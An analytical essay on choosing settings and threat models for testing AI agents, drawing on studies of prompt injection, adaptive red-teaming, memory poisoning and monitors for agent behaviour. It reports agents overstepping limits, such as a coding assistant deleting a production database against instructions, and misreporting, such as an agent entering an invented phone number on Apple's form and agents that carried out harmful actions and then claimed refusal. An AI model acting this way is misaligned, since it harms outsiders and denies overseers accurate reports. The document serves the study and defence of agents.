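# Testing AI agents in live deployments and in controlled environments: the case for choosing the test by its threat model

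## AI agents, test settings and what a test is for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to complete a task over many steps. Its tools may include a web browser, an email account, a command line or a company's database. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test agents to learn what they can do and how they fail. They can run these tests in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach or change, or they can run live tests, in which the agent's actions can affect real accounts, systems or people. Live tests can reveal failures that a sandbox test misses, but they can also harm outsiders, meaning people or organisations that did not agree to take part. The appropriate setting depends on what the testers want to find out and what could go wrong during the test.

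### From answers to actions

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an AI agent runs in a loop: the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members come from ten jurisdictions, makes this loop central to its definition of an agent in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: perception, which takes in web pages, emails and documents; a reasoning core, which is the language model; memory, within and across sessions; and action, through tools.

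AI agents are harder to test because they take actions. When a model without tools makes something up, it produces a false sentence, which a reader can check and throw away. The same error in an agent can alter a file system or transfer money, and Zhang and colleagues stress that such effects may be irreversible.

Scoring only the end result also hides how the agent reached it and how serious any failure was. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app, so the run succeeded on outcome alone. But the logs showed that the agent had entered an invented phone number on Apple's review form, although earlier in the same run it had asked its supervisors for help with missing credentials. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,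 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites worse cases from ordinary use, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A plain success rate counts that deletion and a formatting slip as one failure each. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University, found many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to agents.

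In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) argued that safe autonomy on the open internet requires safe testing there, because sandboxed benchmarks leave out too much of what an agent will meet. They worked with AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that could search the web, read and write files and run its own code. As a safeguard, they proposed a monitor, a second language model that reads each proposed action before the agent takes it, scores how safe it looks, stops the test if the score is too low, and logs suspect behaviour for people to examine. On held-out data the monitor caught 98.3% of the unsafe or off-task outputs, and 82.1% of the outputs it flagged were in fact unsafe or off-task. However, the researchers had found only one off-task output and no dangerous ones among 100 real AutoGPT outputs, so they wrote 57 bad outputs by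 hand and mixed them in. The results therefore mainly show that the monitor was good at spotting staged misbehaviour. Naihin and colleagues presented it as an early step, for models that had already had some human-supervised scrutiny, and said that new frontier models needed more careful testing.

### The range of settings

Testers today have many settings to choose from. The table puts seven of them in rough order of reach.

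| Setting | What the agent reads | What its actions can change | Who else is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools faked by a program | Replies that the program makes up | Nothing outside the program | Nobody |
| Virtual machine with fake services | Files and messages planted by the testers | The virtual machine | Nobody |
| Cyber range | Simulated computers and their data | The simulated network | Nobody, or simulated defenders |
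| Imitation of the web | Stand-ins for real websites | The stand-ins | Simulated users at most |
| Real accounts, consenting participants | Messages from people who agreed to take part | Real accounts and whatever they connect to | Participants |
| Supervised release | Requests from real users | Real systems, while staff watch | Users and outsiders |
| Open deployment | Anything it comes across | Anything its permissions allow | Users and outsiders |

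In the first row, an agent that calls a "send email" tool gets back a plausible confirmation, but no email is sent. The virtual machine in the second row is a computer simulated in software, on which the agent can really run programs and delete files. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises. A typical task in *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is to find a protected piece of data on such a network. WebShop and WebArena, which Naihin and colleagues list among the sandboxed benchmarks, belong in the fourth row because they give an agent sites to shop on or browse without affecting real shops. A closed environment like this, built to look and respond like real websites, networks or people, is an imitation environment. As an example of supervised release, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had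 the model Claude manage a small office shop. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as exposing the agent to real customers, live inventory and actual money, with people monitoring.

Test settings can vary independently in at least four ways: how real the inputs are, how far the agent's actions reach, who else is present, and whether safeguards are on. The order of the table's rows is therefore misleading, because it suggests a single scale with "live" and "controlled" at the two ends. The table has no column for safeguards because testers can turn misuse filters or approval steps on or off in any row.

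The other three can also vary independently. Suppose that testers load a real inbox, with years of correspondence, into an environment where the "send" button does nothing. The inputs are entirely real, but the agent has no reach. ReAct, an agent design from 2023, read real web pages, but Naihin and colleagues note that it had web access only through a limited connection to Wikipedia. Conversely, an agent that attacks an invented company on a cyber range might have an open internet connection, which gives it almost unlimited reach even though its target is fictional.

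Distinguishing the features also helps in interpreting calls for realism, which often don't specify which feature they concern. For example, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models?* calls for tests that fit a system's deployment setting and reflect real user interactions. These requirements concern inputs and circumstances, so testers can largely meet them without letting the agent message people outside the test.

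### The inward and the outward boundary

The word "sandboxed" is ambiguous in a test report because a sandbox can protect two groups. The inward boundary protects the tester's systems, including the machine running the test and the laboratory's network, passwords and data. The outward boundary protects everyone else, such as the owners of websites the agent visits and the people it might email.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives the clearest technical account of how the inward and outward boundaries can be separated. It describes add-ons for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, and classifies isolation along three axes that a tester can set independently. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it may execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which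 external systems the model can interact with, including the internet. Host isolation is more or less by definition the inward boundary, network isolation provides most of the outward one, and limits on tools contribute to both.

In Inspect, the model and the evaluation software run outside the sandbox. The software sends in the commands that the model requests, and only those commands run inside. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the software's documentation, gives shell commands and Python code as typical examples. If a command sends a request to an outside website and the network setting allows it, the action reaches a third party even though the sandbox has worked as configured.

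Naihin and colleagues had already made this point about containers, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine. They argued that containers protect the user from what the agent does locally, but give no comprehensive protection for its dealings with external platforms. A secure virtual machine therefore does not show that a test was harmless to outsiders. In July 2026, UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations without any attempt to break out of their virtual machines.

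### Some borderline cases

The App Store experiment is a useful test of these definitions. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agent in a sandbox, in the normal sense of the word. It worked on an isolated virtual machine, they checked on it daily, and Apple's rules required a human to trigger the public release. But the agent also had working GitHub, Gmail and Apple Developer accounts, hosted a privacy policy at a public address, and put an app into Apple's real review queue. Building and submitting the app took about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later.

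By the definitions above, this was a live test run from inside a sandbox, with a firm inward boundary and a deliberately open outward one. The researchers clearly considered the people at Apple who would be affected. They stopped their two rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's queue, and they told Apple's product security team the results four weeks before publishing. The invented phone number still went through, and they found it only when they read the logs later.

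An evaluation can be "open-world" without being a live test. Kapoor and colleagues count among their "open-world evaluations" an Anthropic project in which an agent spent two weeks writing a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) inside a sandbox, and another project in which an agent played a Pokémon game. Neither is a live test in the sense used here, because the agent's actions stayed in the sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues apply the label based on the overall pattern across five dimensions: whether the setting has live users, services or platforms; how long and complex the task is; how few tasks there are; whether humans may step in; and whether the assessment relies on close reading of logs. Only the first concerns a live setting, so a long, messy project can qualify without one. The two categories overlap a great deal, but readers still need to check whether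 the agent in an open-world evaluation acted outside a sandbox.

A third case was not a test, although the software and the consequences were real. Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox, a browser with a great many users. Kapoor and colleagues hesitate to call this an evaluation because its primary aim was to ship fixes rather than to learn what the agents could do.

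### What a test is for

NAAIMES tells evaluators to decide what a test is for before they develop or run it, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows". Its guidance concentrates on automatically graded tests, mostly of capability, and leaves tests of agents, tendencies and resistance to attack to other documents. The network will give agentic capabilities particular attention in its next round of work, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators need to distinguish four purposes when testing agents.

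A capability test measures the most an agent can do. One success shows that the agent can do a task, so testers may help it past incidental obstacles, give it a generous budget and turn safeguards off. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that publishing an app demonstrates the ability to do so whether or not the agent knows that someone is watching.

That reasoning does not apply to a tendency test, which measures what an agent does unprompted in normal conditions. (NAAIMES calls these propensity evaluations.) Here evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or stated belief that it is being tested, can spoil the result, because an agent that behaves well under observation may not do so otherwise. The test conditions must also be ordinary. The invented phone number shows how easily the two purposes can be confused. It proves that the agent can fabricate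 data on an official form, but it is much less clear how often the agent would do so for an ordinary user. The testers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human help, and they concede that this framing may have encouraged the invention.

Tests of resistance to attackers add an opponent. The opponent may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. An agent that is capable and well behaved in normal use can still do badly on these tests.

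Of the four, ordinary reliability is probably the one that most users care about. Rabanser and colleagues measure it under natural variation and accidental faults, and explicitly exclude attacks. They divide it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means only that harm stays bounded when something goes wrong.

An average success rate is not enough because it does not measure consistency. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has a success rate of 50% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task has the same success rate, but its consistency is 0, and users cannot predict whether a given run will succeed.

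Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise still get a good average. To score safety, they multiply the probability that the agent violates a constraint by the average severity of the violations and subtract the product from 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

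These purposes call for different settings. A consistency score needs many runs under the same conditions, which a sandbox can provide at low cost and the live internet can hardly provide at all. The App Store run cost about $1,000, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations are hard to reproduce exactly and cannot cleanly rank models. A single live run can still reveal a capability or failure that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark.

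Knowing the purpose of a test narrows the choice of setting but does not settle it, because "resistant to attack" or "safe to release" means little without a threat model. A threat model states what the testers want to protect, whom or what they want to protect it from, and what access, ability and goal that threat has.

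## What a threat model specifies, and attackers who adapt

A complete threat model for an agent test has seven parts: the asset, the source of harm, and that source's access, knowledge, ability, goal and budget. If testers leave one out, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Without the budget, for example, readers can't tell whether an assistant that resists 99% of attacks is fairly safe, because the attacker gets one attempt, or rather unsafe, because the attacker gets a hundred.

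Suppose an employee of a small company lets an agent work in her mailbox. The agent can search old messages, open attachments, read her calendar and a shared folder, and write, send and delete mail.

### The seven parts

The assets to protect in this example include the confidential messages in the mailbox, the company's money, and the inboxes of outsiders the assistant might write to. The source of harm is the person or process that could damage an asset, and it need not be an attacker.

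Access is the route by which the source of harm reaches the agent. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated method for attacking personal agents, lets the attacker act only through the agent's surroundings, such as emails, web pages, files and add-on skills. Some earlier work let the attacker message the agent as if they were its user. Attacking from that position is much easier, because a user's request to edit a settings file hardly looks harmful and agents tend not to block it. A stranger who writes to the employee can reach the agent only through its surroundings.

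A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the model and its defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, attackers who see its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and attackers who see only the finished text. A stranger writing to the email assistant might see only whether a reply arrives.

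Ability is what the attacker can do with that access. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. It is allowed to change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but not privileged ones such as the user's own instruction file (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Software rejects any attack that breaks these rules, because an attacking model might otherwise succeed by editing things that no real adversary could reach. The equivalent attacker for the email assistant controls the text of one incoming message but cannot alter the mail program.

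The goal has to be specific enough for testers to check, such as "get the salary spreadsheet sent to an address outside the company" rather than "misuse the assistant". The budget is how many attempts, how much computing time or how much money the attacker has. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, one attacker doesn't know the defence and uses the same pop-up every time, while another may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each.

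This vocabulary comes from computer security and fits accidents less well. An accidental error has no goal, so testers have to write down which outcomes would count as damage. The closest thing to a budget is the number of tasks the agent will handle.

Several other kinds of document look like threat models but lack some of these parts. A list of hazards names bad outcomes. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten, including information leaks, economic harm and lost data, but a tester can't learn from the list alone who would cause a leak or by what route. A catalogue of attacks names methods. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its automated attacker a library of more than 200 strategies, many of which may be irrelevant to an assistant whose attacker can only send it plain text.

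A benchmark is a set of tasks with scoring rules. Every security benchmark has a threat model built into it, even if its makers didn't write one down, and its scores are useful mainly to people who face that threat. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red-teaming with the older practice in network security and finds that AI red teams often concentrate on the model, ignore easier ways to reach the same goal, and speculate about attackers without evidence about real ones. In the email example, an attacker who can guess the employee's password doesn't need prompt injection.

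### Five sources of harm for one email assistant

The same assistant needs five rather different tests, depending on where the harm comes from.

| Source of harm | Who takes part | What the testers plant | What counts as failure | What they must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | A tester who plays a dishonest employee | Harmful requests | The assistant helps, for instance by sending fraudulent mail to the address book | All outgoing mail |
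| Malicious third party | A tester who plays an honest employee, and another who can only send her mail | A message with hidden instructions | The assistant carries out the hidden instructions | Outgoing mail, the planted message and anything the assistant stored in memory |
| Agent overstepping its task | An honest employee, no attacker | An obstacle, and a forbidden way round it | The assistant takes the forbidden way, even if it finishes the task | Everything its permissions reach |
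| Honest error | An honest employee, no attacker | Ordinary confusion, such as two contacts with one surname | Mail to the wrong person, or a lost message | Sending and deletion |
| Corruption of the test apparatus | An attacker who controls content that the assistant reads, or the assistant itself | Hostile content aimed at the testing software | A change to the logs, the scores or the tester's machine | The tester's machine, passwords and records |

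If the employee using the assistant is malicious, the assistant fails by obeying. The asset at risk belongs to someone else, such as a colleague or the recipient of a fraudulent message, so testers can't judge the assistant by whether the employee is satisfied. If the attacker is a third party, the employee is innocent and wants something done, so the test must include a legitimate task. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

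Tests of attacks by malicious third parties can also end too early. *AutoRedClaw* divides an attack into an injection phase, which corrupts the agent's long-term memory, settings or skills, and a trigger phase, in which the agent does the damage. If the email assistant has long-term memory, a message it reads on Monday might cause harm on Thursday. Testers would miss that harm if they stopped the run after the assistant answered Monday's mail, and they would contaminate their next run if they forgot to wipe the memory.

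Failure is harder to define when there is no attacker. An out-of-scope action goes beyond what the testers intended the task to allow, so they must write down that intention before the run. Jung and colleagues add two conditions that help make such a test fair. The agent must be able to fulfil the user's request safely, and the user must not have requested or authorised the harm. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to email the week's report to a client contact named in a shared document. The agent makes five tool calls, and an internal report leaves the company. A filter that checks one action at a time would miss the leak because each call is allowed.

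They ran such scenarios on a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools. An automated red-teamer constructed 250 candidate scenarios for each model. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a harmful outcome in 7.6% of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 18.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.6% and GLM-5.2 in 31.6%. Ordinary users should not expect failures at these rates, because the red-teamer was trying to cause them. It could also build in causes ranging from poor planning to prompt injection, so the percentages combine accidents with attacks. A company worried only about its assistant's own mistakes would need separate figures for the two.

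Overstepping and honest error can look the same from outside. If the assistant sends a report to the wrong client, it may have confused two names, or it may have found the right folder locked and sent something else to get the job done. Testers need the log of the run to tell which happened and choose a remedy. A confirmation screen may catch a mistaken name, but an assistant that works around locked folders needs narrower permissions.

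The threat model should include corruption of the test apparatus, even when nobody is studying it, because it can invalidate all the other results. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines this threat in agents that carry out security tests. The attacker controls the system the agent is testing and tries to take over the machine of the person running the agent. The study assumes a weak attacker, who has no prior knowledge of the user or the agent and can only change the target system. An email test is similarly vulnerable if a second language model grades the transcripts, since the grader reads the same hostile text as the assistant. In this row, the inward boundary matters most, whereas in the other four rows the main concern is mail that reaches outsiders.

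### Changing the threat model and keeping the agent

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) turns the threat model into a setting that testers can change. It adds attacks to existing test environments. The tester specifies which component the attacker controls (the user, a web page, a product catalogue), which attack to use, and how to check whether it succeeded. Software called a gateway then inserts the hostile content at the right point in the run. For the email assistant, a tester could name incoming mail as the component, choose a hidden-instruction attack, and check whether a certain file reached an outside address. To test a malicious user instead, the tester would edit a few lines without changing the assistant. The attacker's knowledge and budget have no separate settings, so they depend on the attack the tester chooses.

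Boisvert and colleagues tried this on simulated customer service agents. In 50 airline tasks, a malicious user sought compensation or upgrades they were not entitled to. In 115 retail tasks, a malicious product catalogue was designed to extract the customer's name and postcode. The malicious user succeeded in 2.7% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29.3% with GPT-4o, but the malicious catalogue succeeded more often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (39.1%) than with GPT-4o (34.8%). When they also took into account how many tasks the agents completed, they found that no agent was best against every threat model.

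Both models date from 2024, so the finding is useful to testers today mainly as a warning about rankings. The gap on the catalogue attack is only about four percentage points. More importantly, the source of harm can't fully explain the jump from 2.7% to 39.1%, because the tasks, the agent's design and the attacker's goal also changed. Still, a company that had chosen its agent on the malicious-user figures alone would not have known how that agent would handle a hostile catalogue.

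In a second experiment, instructions hidden in advertising banners hijacked GPT-4o in 80.7% of tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. Adding a second model as a guard, which aborted the task whenever it detected an attack, reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed no tasks under attack. If the email assistant had the same guard, an outsider could stop it from working by sending a single suspicious message. Whether that counts as a successful defence depends on whether the testers listed the employee's ability to get her mail answered among the assets.

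The DTap platform applies the same approach on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and copied the interfaces agents use with the real services. Their benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 tasks with an indirect attacker, who plants material for the agent to find, and 1,878 with a direct attacker, who is the user. They tested eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. For five of these combinations, the table gives the share of attacks that fully achieved their goal.

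| Agent framework and model | Indirect attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini-3-Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |

The ranking of agents again depends on the attacker. Among agents that complete at least 75% of ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust under both threat models. On attack rates alone, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Code against indirect attackers. Its rate averaged 17.7% but was 42.4% on office workflow tasks, so the average is a poor guide for an employee choosing an email assistant. Email, chat and calendar services were generally more vulnerable than financial ones.

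DTap also shows why the definition of failure matters. Agents on two of the frameworks frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their final message, so a tester who read only that message would have recorded a refusal. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by checking the state of the simulated service, for instance whether a payment went through.

An automated red-teamer generated the attacks and had up to ten rounds to break an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues kept the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on the other agents. This makes the comparison repeatable, but it may favour agents that differ most from the GPT-5.1 agent. Most agents in the table also never faced attacks adapted to them.

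### Whole agents and single moments

Tests like DTap require a whole simulated office. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark that needs less setup because it tests the language model inside an agent at single moments of a run. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software sends it the full context every time, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Testers can therefore reconstruct the model's exact input at a dangerous moment without running the rest of the agent.

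They call each reconstruction a threat snapshot. It describes the agent and its current state, and includes the full context, the attacker's objective, the place where the attack text goes, and a rule that scores the model's next output from 0 to 1. For the email assistant, a snapshot might freeze the run just after the assistant opens a hostile message. Testers could then swap in hundreds of different messages and see what the model does next.

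Bazinska and colleagues turned ten snapshots into an online game to obtain strong attacks. The 947 players they recruited produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The final benchmark uses the 210 best. For every snapshot, each of 34 models faces 21 attacks at each of three defence levels. Each attack is repeated five times, giving 3,150 scored outputs per model, and the vulnerability score is the average of those scores. Models generally did better when they reasoned before answering, while size made no meaningful difference.

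The models' ranking stayed fairly stable across defence levels but changed with the type of attack. A model might resist instructions hidden in a document but do worse when the attacker wanted it to call a tool. This agrees with the DoomArena result. It is also cleaner evidence in one respect, because b3 holds the surrounding software constant.

A snapshot gains this control by starting after a great deal has already gone wrong. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure how likely the agent is to retrieve a poisoned document, or how the attack spreads through later steps. The email assistant might never open the hostile message, or the mail program might ask the employee before sending anything to a new address. A snapshot score can therefore overstate the danger of the complete system. It can also understate it, as in the case of the five permitted tool calls that leaked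 a report. Bazinska and colleagues suggest breaking a longer attack into a chain of snapshots, but testers have to think of the chain first. So b3 is most useful for choosing a model to build on, and the finished assistant still needs its own test.

### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

A fixed attack is one that testers wrote earlier, usually against another system. Developers can train a model to resist it or add a filter that recognises it, which improves the score even if the underlying weakness remains. An adaptive attacker studies the system and changes method after each failure, looking for weaknesses the developers haven't covered.

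The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an early measurement of the difference in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so the attackers hadn't needed to know the details of the environment they were targeting.

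That model is long out of date, and the 81% is no guide to current agents. The experiment is still a good illustration, because the agent stayed the same and only the attackers' effort changed.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help out of a model). They attacked each one with methods adapted to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, attack success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. Each defence kept its original test set-up, so the rates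 are not comparable from one defence to another, but differences in set-up can't easily explain the gap within each defence.

The strength of the attacks in a fixed collection also matters. In b3, the 210 selected attacks averaged a score of 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for the attacks that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly. Part of this gap arises because they chose the 210 for their high scores. Even so, a developer who tests a model on the public set will find that it looks much more secure than it would on the full benchmark.

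By 2026, developers had automated much of the work of adapting attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the task. The training environments include simulated mailboxes, in which GPT-Red may edit the body of an email. During an attack, it can try a draft on the defender and revise it based on the result. GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human participants had on scenarios from a 2025 public competition.

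OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and that model's results depend heavily on who is attacking. Against the fixed human attacks from the competition, Wallace and colleagues report no genuine failure. When GPT-Red could adapt its attacks in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On attacks and task types that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. A buyer who saw only the first result would think prompt injection was solved, but Wallace and colleagues say it is not.

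The 4% may not hold for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned patterns specific to them. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. But they tested the model without the finished product's additional safeguards, which would make a real attack harder.

Fixed attacks sometimes do as well as adaptive ones. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teamer that records why an attack worked and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It was tested on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running three different models. Given one attempt at each unseen case, the red-teamer succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival automated method. But on the DTap cases, replaying the published attacks worked slightly better, succeeding 48.6% of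 the time on Claude Code and 37.1% on Codex, compared with 47.6% and 36.7% for the red-teamer.

I don't think this favours fixed attacks in general, because the DTap attacks had themselves been optimised and nobody could learn from a failure in the final round.

 These results mean only that a good fixed attack can match an adaptive attacker who gets a single try.

Old attacks are also useful for checking whether a known weakness has returned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with a threat model, having automated tools and then human experts look for attacks, and turning each discovery into an automatic test that every later version must pass. If the email assistant fails such a test, its developers know it is vulnerable to that attack, but passing shows only that it resists the attacks they have already seen.

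### Repeated attempts

Many evaluations give the attacker one attempt per case, although an outsider can easily send the employee another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives about 63%. The attacker's chances pass one half at the 69th attempt.

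The formula also shows that a small test with no successful attacks proves little. Suppose that testers make 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 3% per attempt, this would still happen about one time in twenty. But at that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition by trying each of five attacks 25 times. The malicious tasks ranged from emailing an untrusted recipient a harmless message to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. With p = 57% and k = 25, the formula predicts almost 100%.

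The prediction fails because the five tasks have different success rates. For example, the measured figures would fit a case in which one task never succeeds and the other four succeed 71% of the time. Repeated attempts would then make success nearly certain on those four but leave the fifth at zero. The tasks also differ in severity. CAISI recommends reporting each one separately because a stolen file matters far more than a harmless email.

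The formula can be badly wrong when some targets are more vulnerable than others. If an attack always works on 1% of mailboxes and never works on the other 99%, its average success rate is 1%. But 100 attempts on one randomly chosen mailbox have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while the formula gives 63%. Detection also lowers the attacker's chances, since a mail filter may block the sender after a few suspicious messages.

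Learning has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent tries or in sequence, where it could learn from each response. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Testers therefore can't reliably estimate long-run risk from a single-attempt success rate, because the estimate could be too high or too low. They need to run repeated attempts under the conditions that the threat model describes and report the success rate at several values of k.

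### How much the attacker may spend

A threat model sets a budget for the attacker's attempts. Without that limit, a failed test could show only that the testers were persistent, because under the formula, for any p above zero, the result approaches 100% as k grows. If the budget is 50 messages from a stranger, testers can find out whether the email assistant withstands them, and the company can decide whether that is good enough for the mail it handles.

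Nasr and colleagues are stricter, arguing that evaluators should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break it. They think a defence that fails after a day on a rented cluster of processors offers no real computational security. This is a sensible standard for researchers who publish a general-purpose defence, since they can't know who will attack it. A company deploying one assistant knows more about its likely attackers and can set a limit, provided it bases that limit on the attackers' circumstances and not on its own testing budget.

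A threat model is more useful if it sets separate budgets for rehearsal and for attempts on the real target. One well-known automated attack uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a short piece of text. Nobody could send the employee that many emails unnoticed, but an attacker could run the queries on their own copy of the assistant and send her only the result. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* includes an attacker of this kind, who prepares pages against one agent and uses them on another without further queries.

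GPT-Red has done something similar outside the laboratory. An AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its objectives against the real system: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. A cap on messages to the real machine would have done little to limit GPT-Red's earlier practice in the simulation.

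A budget set for a single attacker can also be too small when many people attack the same product. About 6% of the attacks in the b3 game succeeded, which amounted to more than 10,000 working attacks, and any player could have shared one with others. For a widely used email assistant, the relevant budget is closer to the combined budget of all its attackers than to the budget of one.

If the assistant fails within a realistic budget, the company can require the employee's approval for any message to a new address, or keep the salary files out of the shared folder, rather than wait for a model that never fails. The testers can then give the attacker the same budget again and measure what a successful attack still achieves.

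## How far a sandbox result carries over to deployment

Even if the email assistant withstands fifty hostile messages in a sandbox, it could still fail in the employee's real mailbox for three reasons. The sandbox may lack features that cause trouble in real use, such as a mail server that times out halfway through sending. The simulated people, including the attackers, may behave unlike real ones. The assistant may also notice that it is being tested and act differently.

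Each gap between the sandbox and deployment needs its own remedy. A more detailed copy of the mail system won't make a simulated customer more convincing, and even if the copy is perfect, an agent may conclude from the task's wording that it is being tested. The gaps can also raise or lower a score. Leaving out pop-ups makes a task easier, while a faulty imitation page can make it impossible.

### Features missing from the environment

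Web agents provide much of the evidence here, because researchers have tested them both on live sites and on copies. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run. Developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. On the new tasks, OpenAI's Operator succeeded 61.3% of the time and Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 56.3% of the time, while the other four agents succeeded about 30% of the time.

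WebVoyager also runs on live sites, so moving from a sandbox to the live web doesn't explain this drop. Xue and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's inflated scores to easy tasks, a narrow choice of 15 websites, and an automatic grader that often accepted agents' false claims of success. To check how easy the tasks were, they wrote a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of their own. Comparing the two benchmarks gives good evidence that tasks and grading affect scores, but it doesn't show how much a copied website would have inflated them.

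In newer results, agents don't always score lower on live sites than on imitation ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which uses self-hosted imitations. Both scores are the company's own, and they aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard lists a top score of 97.0%, with a warning that entries used different judges. In the independent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result on the same benchmark was 42.3%, from the older GPT-5 in a simpler agent framework.

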